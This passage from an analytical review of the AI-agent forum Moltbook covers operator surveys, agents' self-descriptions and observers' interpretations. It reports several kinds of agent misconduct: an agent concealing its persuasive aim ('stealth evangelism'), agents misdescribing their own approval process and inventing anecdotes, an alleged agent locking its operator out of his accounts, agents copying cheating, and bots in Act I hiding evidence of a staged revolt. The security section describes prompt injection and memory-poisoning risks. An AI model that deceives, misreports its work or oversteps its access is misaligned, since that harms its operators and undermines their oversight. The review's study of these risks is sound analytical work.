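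The researchers also surveyed 53 operators whose agents were still active and more distinctive than the median. Of the 35 whose agents had above-median variety, 69 percent said they judged their agent partly by its originality, compared with 39 percent of the 18 whose agents had less variety.

Operators in both groups adjusted their agents about equally often, but they changed different things. Among those who had made a change, 13 of 33 operators of more varied agents had most recently changed the model settings, tools or sources of information, compared with 1 of 17 operators of less varied agents. Operators of less varied agents had more often changed the stored memory or context (8 of 17, compared with 6 of 33). This fits the explanation above, since a new source brings in outside text, while a bigger memory may just give an agent more of its own text. But the groups are small, and an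 operator may have changed the memory because the agent was already repeating itself.

The study can't show that the operators' efforts caused the variety. The researchers chose the interviewees by how their agents wrote, and the agents ran on different models. Moltbook also doesn't record whether an operator drafted or edited a post, so operators may have helped write the posts of some of the most original agents.

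In weeks when distinctive agents made up a larger share of a submolt, the other agents there wrote slightly more varied posts, possibly because of the distinctive agents' influence. The estimate was positive in all six versions of the analysis but clearly different from zero in only two.

### What the agents answered

The researchers asked each interviewee to pass four questions to his agent and return the answers unedited, and six did. The questions covered what the agent posted, how its human influenced those posts, how the agent influenced its human, and what a future version of itself should carry forward.

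User K's agent said it built its posts from a current event, a less obvious historical parallel, an idea from a named thinker and a question. User J's agent wrote about how little agents can do in the physical world. It explained that it hoped to make other agents want to hire a human and would mention J's project only if they asked, an approach it called "stealth evangelism". Without that explanation, a reader could easily have taken the posts for the agent's own frustration.

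On the second question, most of the agents credited their operators with the general direction and themselves with the wording. User H's agent claimed that it could not post replies without his approval. H told the researchers that there was no approval step and that the agent posted and replied automatically every three hours. Evidently, an agent can be wrong about how it works even when its description is simple and confident.

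Asked about influence, User I's agent called itself a mirror that helped him see his own assumptions. K's agent objected to the word "shape" and described itself as one input among others. In notes to their future selves, K's agent advised skipping a reply rather than forcing a clever comparison, and E's recommended the posts in which it had "risked being wrong in public".

These answers are better evidence of what the operators had put into their agents than of any inner life. User E had built his agent's character around a book by the psychologist Jordan Peterson, and its answers are full of talk about order, chaos and meaning. User I had given his agent a theory of worldviews from his professional work, and the agent applied it to nearly everything.

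### Could the agents have kept it going alone?

Most operators evidently didn't leave their agents running. An agent will keep posting for as long as its computer runs and somebody pays for the model, so if they had, posts could have kept appearing on Moltbook for years with little human attention.

The forum also depended on people for new members, because each agent needs a computer and access to a model, which a human operator usually provided. Once few curious operators were left to join, the number of new agents fell to a few tens a day, and the existing agents did not bring in enough others to offset the drop.

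The agents that lasted often had operators who regularly adjusted them. Of the 53 operators in the survey, 50 had changed their agent's setup, and about two-thirds made changes at least once a week. About half said they kept the agent on Moltbook to experiment, learn or do research, which means much of the remaining activity depended on operators staying interested.

None of this proves that a society of agents must decline without people. Nobody has compared identical agents on a forum over several months, half with fresh material from their operators and half without. Some tasks could also supply new material. An agent that repairs software or follows the news will regularly encounter things no other agent has written about, so it might have something new to post even if its operator never touched its files.

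## What did observers take the episode to mean?

Most of the well-known opinions about Moltbook date from its first ten days, when the forum was growing fast and hardly anyone had measured what was happening on it. The technologist Perry Metzger compared it to a Rorschach test, with people "seeing what they expect to see", according to Futurism. This is true of some observers, but others revised their views within days, and at least one said in advance what evidence would change his mind.

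### The singularity

Elon Musk commented twice on Moltbook on X. On Friday 30 January, he replied "Yeah" to a post by Bill Lee, a board member of the cryptocurrency company BitGo, that read "We're in the singularity." On Saturday, Musk wrote that it was "just the very early stages". *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) defines the singularity as a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and control and keeps improving itself. The futurist Ray Kurzweil uses the word for a merger of human and machine intelligence, which he expects by 2045.

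Musk didn't explain his remarks, and nothing on the forum showed AI improving itself in this way. Agents could rewrite their own files and exchange tips, but posting didn't change the models they ran on. The agents that stayed for weeks became more repetitive.

*Welcome to Moltbook*, a long collection of early reactions, includes an argument by the economist Alex Tabarrok that superintelligence was emerging as a network rather than a single machine. He wrote that humanity's intelligence had exploded over the last few centuries because people became smarter as a network, not as individuals. For this to happen on Moltbook, agents would have had to build on one another's work. But most comments went unanswered, and the socialization study found that agents' later posts moved no closer to what they had read. This network wasn't getting smarter, though agents with a common task might do better.

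### What Karpathy withdrew and what he kept

In his first post, Andrej Karpathy called Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". A takeoff is a rapid rise in AI's abilities beyond those of humans. He wrote that the agents were "self-organizing" and even discussing how to speak privately.

Who wrote the private-spaces post that Karpathy shared is disputed. MIT Technology Review attributed it to a person posing as a bot. But whoever messaged Karpathy in the name of the agent Eudaemon_0 claimed to have written the post and described "working with my human every step of the way". The agent's operator could have typed that message too. If the message is true, an agent and its operator produced the post together, which falls short of agents organizing themselves.

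Karpathy posted a long follow-up late on the same Friday. He conceded that much of the activity was garbage, that people had explicitly prompted or faked many of the posts, and that he was maybe "overhyping" what readers could see that day. He called the site a dumpster fire and advised people not to run the software on their computers. Futurism presents the follow-up as a retreat after reality set in, but he posted it the same day the press began quoting his first post.

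He stood by his larger claim, saying he was "pretty sure" that he was not overhyping large networks of autonomous agents in principle. About 150,000 agents, each with its own data, tools and instructions, were now writing to one shared, persistent forum, and he thought it was hard to predict what such networks would do as they grew. He doubted that a coordinated "skynet" was forming, though he said the forum resembled "the toddler version" of a takeoff story.

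His figure for the network's size was much too high because it counted registrations rather than active agents. His forecasts were somewhat more accurate. He expected botnet-like activity, and a week later four accounts that probably shared one script flooded the comments. He also expected "viruses of text" that spread from agent to agent, but nobody has documented one on Moltbook.

### Theater and imitation

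On 6 February, MIT Technology Review called Moltbook "peak AI theater". *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the article's argument that even the posts by bots were "more puppetry than autonomy". Cobus Greyling, whose company Kore.ai builds agent systems for businesses, told the magazine that from setup to publishing, "nothing happens without explicit human direction".

Greyling's claim is too strong. An operator has to set up an agent, but the timer can wake it while the operator sleeps. Wilson and colleagues' thirteen agents posted for a week without anyone ordering any of the posts. The puppet comparison fits the posts that operators did order, but nobody knows what share of the total those were. A remark in Axios' *No humans needed* (2026) fits the evidence better. Aakash Gupta, who writes about product management, said that human oversight had "moved up one level", from supervising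 every message to supervising the connection.

A related view is that the agents were imitating what they had read, regardless of who started them. The Economist's *A social network for AI agents is full of introspection—and threats* (2026) offered this explanation, since training data includes a lot of social media. Scott Alexander had already made a similar point in his first Astral Codex Ten article. Reddit is one of the main sources of training text, and an earlier forum of bots, r/SubredditSimulator, had shown how well programs could imitate it.

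Invented anecdotes support this view. One operator found that his agent had posted about a conversation with him that never took place. He guessed that 90 percent of the anecdotes on the forum were untrue. Another agent thanked a peer for a workflow and wrote that it used to spend weeks debating designs, though OpenClaw agents had existed for only a few weeks. The models' training data included similar stories that people had told on Reddit.

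The training text contained nothing about Moltbook, so an agent that reported a fault in the forum's commenting, or complained about the flood of token commands, must have been using something it had read while running. Alexander suggested that the agents were "playing themselves", meaning each imitated a Redditor who had that agent's files and tasks. This describes the better posts well and explains how a post can be an imitation and also contain true information.

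On 12 February, the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 declared that everything about Moltbook was hype. It described agents as engineering pipelines in which a model's output can start other programs, and accused enthusiasts of reading sentience into them. The description is accurate, but a pipeline can still buy a car or give away a password. The accusation doesn't apply to Karpathy, who was impressed by the number of agents and their tools and didn't claim in his posts that the agents felt anything.

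Steinberger's comparison to performance art draws attention to the audience. He wrote that if he had learned anything from the "insane stream of messages" he was receiving, it was to take AI psychosis seriously. The term refers to people losing touch with reality through their dealings with chatbots. His inbox isn't a representative sample of the public, but he was better placed than most to see how some people were reacting.

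### Slop from better agents

Simon Willison told the New York Times that most of the content was "complete slop". He said one bot would wonder whether it was conscious, and others would play out science fiction from their training data. In *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*, Willison recalls that the reporter planned to describe him as "intrigued" by this, but he asked for "entertained" because he had seen the same thing in earlier projects. But he also saw the agents as evidence that the technology had become significantly more powerful within a few months, and that people really wanted such assistants.

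These opinions are compatible, because a dull post about consciousness is weak evidence about whether the agent that wrote it can do its job. The work some agents described, such as controlling an Android phone, was better evidence of their ability. Karpathy wrote on 26 February that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Sam Altman made a similar distinction at a Cisco conference in early February, when he said that Moltbook might be a passing fad but OpenClaw was not. He was not neutral, since OpenAI hired Steinberger that month. He was largely right about the forum, which still runs but has lost more than 90% of its weekly active agents. There is less evidence about OpenClaw. Its developers were still revising its files in November 2026, but that doesn't show how many people use it. The idea appealed even to people who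 distrusted the program. Karpathy was still wary of running OpenClaw in late February, but he bought a small computer to experiment with "Claws", his name for assistants of this type.

### A shared fiction that might have effects

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote that Moltbook was "creating a shared fictional context for a bunch of AIs", according to Bellard (2026). On this view, an agent that joins the Church of Molt is continuing a story that another agent or a person began, whether or not it believes the story.

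Fictional posts matter more if the agents act on them. In his second Astral Codex Ten article, Alexander asked whether the agents' posts had real causes and effects, setting aside whether the agents meant what they wrote. For example, an agent's complaint that it hates working on a cryptocurrency site has a real cause if the agent is working on one and is more likely to complain when the work goes badly. The complaint has a real effect if the agent is more likely to choose an online shop over a cryptocurrency site when its operator next offers that choice. Alexander would then call the agent annoyed and leave philosophers to decide what it feels.

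He compared this to a man playing a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair. If the man plays the part so faithfully that he recruits a horde and overthrows the mayor, it hardly matters whether he is still pretending.

Alexander's verdict after the first weekend was "not too real yet", because agents had founded a great many projects and continued almost none. He gave examples of what would count. Agents whose religion forbade using tools on the Sabbath might stop using them in their ordinary work, or a thread about memory loss might lead to software that people actually installed. Several possible effects have some evidence, though most of it is weak:

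| Possible effect outside the forum | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Two Indonesian operators' agents met and made an introduction | One of the operators reported it |
| An agent earned about $1 in cryptocurrency for reviewing a product | Alexander thought it had probably happened |
| Converts to the Church of Molt received new character files | The church's script made the change, but its effect on their other work is unknown |
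| An agent locked its operator out of his accounts | The operator said so, and Alexander didn't believe him |
| Agents went on strike on 1 March | No known report that it took place |

The introduction and the payment would pass the test, but both were very small effects. The strike was a poor test in practice because only three agents had signed up when Alexander wrote, and probably nobody but their operators would have noticed if they had switched models for a day.

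The lockout, if true, was the most dramatic case. An operator said he had told his agent to "save the environment", after which it repeatedly posted comments urging other agents to save water by writing less. He then said that it had locked him out and that a friend had to unplug the small computer it ran on. Alexander thought this was far beyond anything other OpenClaw agents had managed. *Welcome to Moltbook* suggests that it may have begun as a joke and got out of hand. Even if the whole story is true, the agent was acting on its operator's instruction, not on anything it had read on the forum, so the case provides little evidence about whether a shared fiction can change an agent's behavior.

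No one has yet documented a case in which reading Moltbook substantially changed how an agent did its other work. Vaid's experiments show that such a change is possible, since agents readily copied a teammate's cheating on the problem they were working on. An operator could test the forum's effect by giving two identical agents the same jobs for a month, letting only one of them read Moltbook, and comparing their work.

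Alexander expected his verdict to change as models became able to complete longer tasks. He estimated that the model many agents used could complete tasks that take humans about four hours, and expected that limit to double every five months. METR, a group that measures AI abilities, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. Meanwhile, the forum had become quieter and more repetitive. This suggests that the ability to complete longer tasks isn't enough on its own to turn the fiction into something more. It isn't a fair test of his prediction, though, because few operators were asking their agents to run a religion or a strike, and many may not have been using the best models.

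### A rehearsal for real risks

Some observers thought the posts were trivial but the arrangement was dangerous. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI hype, wrote in UnHerd on 5 February that Moltbook was "an accident waiting to happen". An OpenClaw agent acts with its operator's permissions, so the protections that normally keep one program out of another's data don't stop it. Kantrowitz (2026) judged in *The First AI Social Network Is a Warning Shot* that the bots were mostly role-playing this time. He worried that a small flaw, such as a poisoned prompt, could spread through a swarm of agents too fast for people to follow.

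Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* traces the danger to what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of private data, text from strangers and a way to send messages out. The security company Palo Alto Networks added memory as a fourth element. An attacker could leave several harmless-looking fragments for an agent to save in its notes, and the agent might later combine them into an instruction.

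404 Media had reported the open database on 31 January, before these observers wrote, so there was no longer any doubt that the forum was carelessly run. Their larger fear, that an attack could spread from agent to agent or wait in an agent's memory, is still a prediction.

Platformer also compares Moltbook with earlier experiments. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Google had 25 agents play the residents of a simulated small town called Smallville. Some social behavior emerged, but the models were more primitive and needed a lot of prompting. In 2024, the pseudonymous researcher janus ran a project called Act I, in which bots talked with humans and with one another. In one well-known case, the bots attempted a revolution, backed out and tried to hide the evidence.

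After Act I, a forum where agents announced revolts and then abandoned them was not very surprising. *Welcome to Moltbook* says that the main surprise was how boring and clichéd most of it was. The larger difference was that an OpenClaw agent might be connected to an inbox and a payment card, while Smallville's residents lived in a sandbox. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in the essay *Into the mist* that Moltbook was the first "agent ecology" to combine scale with the messiness of the real world.

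Clark expected agents to trade with one another, pay humans for small jobs, and post in the hope of influencing future models trained on the forum. The market for human labor has been slow to develop. Alexander found agents trying to start one in the first week, but no one was hiring or offering to work. In the summer, User J's agent was still trying to interest other agents in hiring a human.

Several of these observers were glad that Moltbook existed. Alexander hoped AI companies wouldn't shut it down, because he wanted people to see agents behave strangely while they were still "silly lobster-Redditors" that anyone could switch off. He also asked whether safety training would stop agents that played at plotting if they became competent, or would fail because a lobster forum is so unlike the conversations they were trained on. None of the plots got far enough to show which would happen.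 A laboratory would be a better place to find out, because researchers there know what instructions the agents received.

### Autoreflection

Lewis offers a way to describe what agents wrote about themselves without deciding whether they are conscious. She calls a system autoreflective if it meets four criteria:

- **Situated awareness:** it identifies itself as operating in an environment that acts on it.
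- **Architectural congruence:** it can describe some of its own parts, rules or limits.
- **Analysis from architecture:** it uses those descriptions as evidence about its own state.
- **Incorporation and expansion:** it acts on its conclusions and takes the responses into its own system.

She gives the example of a thermometer that reads 45°C and sends the number to a phone, which is only reporting. If a thermometer could reason that sunlight doesn't explain the reading at midnight in winter, check the smoke detector, revise its explanation and protect its casing, it would be autoreflective. Calling it that wouldn't require asking whether it felt hot.

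One of her cases is Eudaemon_0. On 4 February an account called SHAKEAI announced that Eudaemon_0 had merged with it. Six minutes later Eudaemon_0 denied this and warned other agents to check who had written a post, which is good evidence for the first criterion. It also described the files it loaded each session and reasoned from them that "i am not the same instance that wrote any of those posts", which covers the second and third criteria.

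For the fourth criterion, Lewis traces words that one agent borrowed from another. AI-Noon, an agent that reminded a Muslim family of prayer times, had introduced two Islamic terms to the forum, *ikhlas* (sincere practice) and *riya* (practice for show). It also explained the *isnad*, the chain of narrators by which scholars judge whether a saying of the Prophet is authentic. Eudaemon_0 began using the terms within hours of AI-Noon's first comment on one of its posts, and kept using them. It applied the isnad to skill files, arguing that agents should know who had written and checked a file before running it.

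Other agents used "isnad" in 4,618 posts and comments, or about one in 460 of everything in Lewis's archive. Of these, 1,431 mention Eudaemon_0 and only 34 mention AI-Noon. This is some of the best evidence that an idea spread between agents on Moltbook, and the studies of replies could easily have missed it. But Lewis counts posts and comments rather than agents, so a few talkative accounts may have written many of them.

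Lewis reasons that Eudaemon_0 must have kept the terms in either its memory files or its public posts, and then concludes that it had modified its memory files. This is the weak point in her case, because she didn't have the files and the public posts are enough to explain what she saw. An agent that saw "isnad" in the feed on every visit could keep using it without saving anything. Alexander suggested another explanation, that the messaging app built by Eudaemon_0's operator kept AI-Noon's messages in its prompt. The operator could also have added the terms by hand.

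Lewis could reply that the app and the operator are parts of the system, since her definition allows humans in the causal chain. But then a program that saves its messages would meet much of the fourth criterion, and we would learn much less from an agent meeting it. The first two criteria may already be fairly easy to meet, because OpenClaw puts a description of the agent into its prompt. Dated copies of Eudaemon_0's files would show who added the terms and when.

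### Opinions before data, and arguments about words

Musk and Karpathy gave their opinions by 31 January. The Economist, Willison, Clark and Platformer followed on 2 February, and Marcus and MIT Technology Review later that week. The first version of Li's timing study is dated 7 February. The early skeptics therefore had little more data than the enthusiasts. They were right about the lack of conversation partly because they knew how earlier bots had behaved, but some were too sure that humans had directed everything.

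Unusually, Holtz had been collecting data when he described the forum as "6,000 bots yelling into the void and repeating themselves", a remark that Bellard quotes. Alexander drew on an early paper about the forum's shallow threads in reaching a verdict, and Lewis had an archive of the first twelve days.

Some of the disagreements are about facts. Studies have largely settled one of these by finding that the agents mostly didn't hold long conversations. Another is how many posts operators ordered, but the answer is in private logs. A third is Alexander's question about effects on the agents' other work, which hardly anyone has tried to measure.

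Other disagreements would remain even with a complete set of logs. *Welcome to Moltbook* says that most of what happened was real, while Alexander calls the forum "mostly fake". Both can be right, because the first means that agents wrote most of the posts, and the second means that the posts had few causes or effects in the outside world.

Petar Radanliev, a cybersecurity expert at Oxford, objected to the idea that the agents were acting of their own accord, and called their behavior "automated coordination, not self-directed decision-making". If an agent wakes on a timer, reads a character file that its operator wrote, and chooses to post about its memory, Radanliev would call this automation and Lewis might call it autoreflection, though they could agree on everything in the agent's log.
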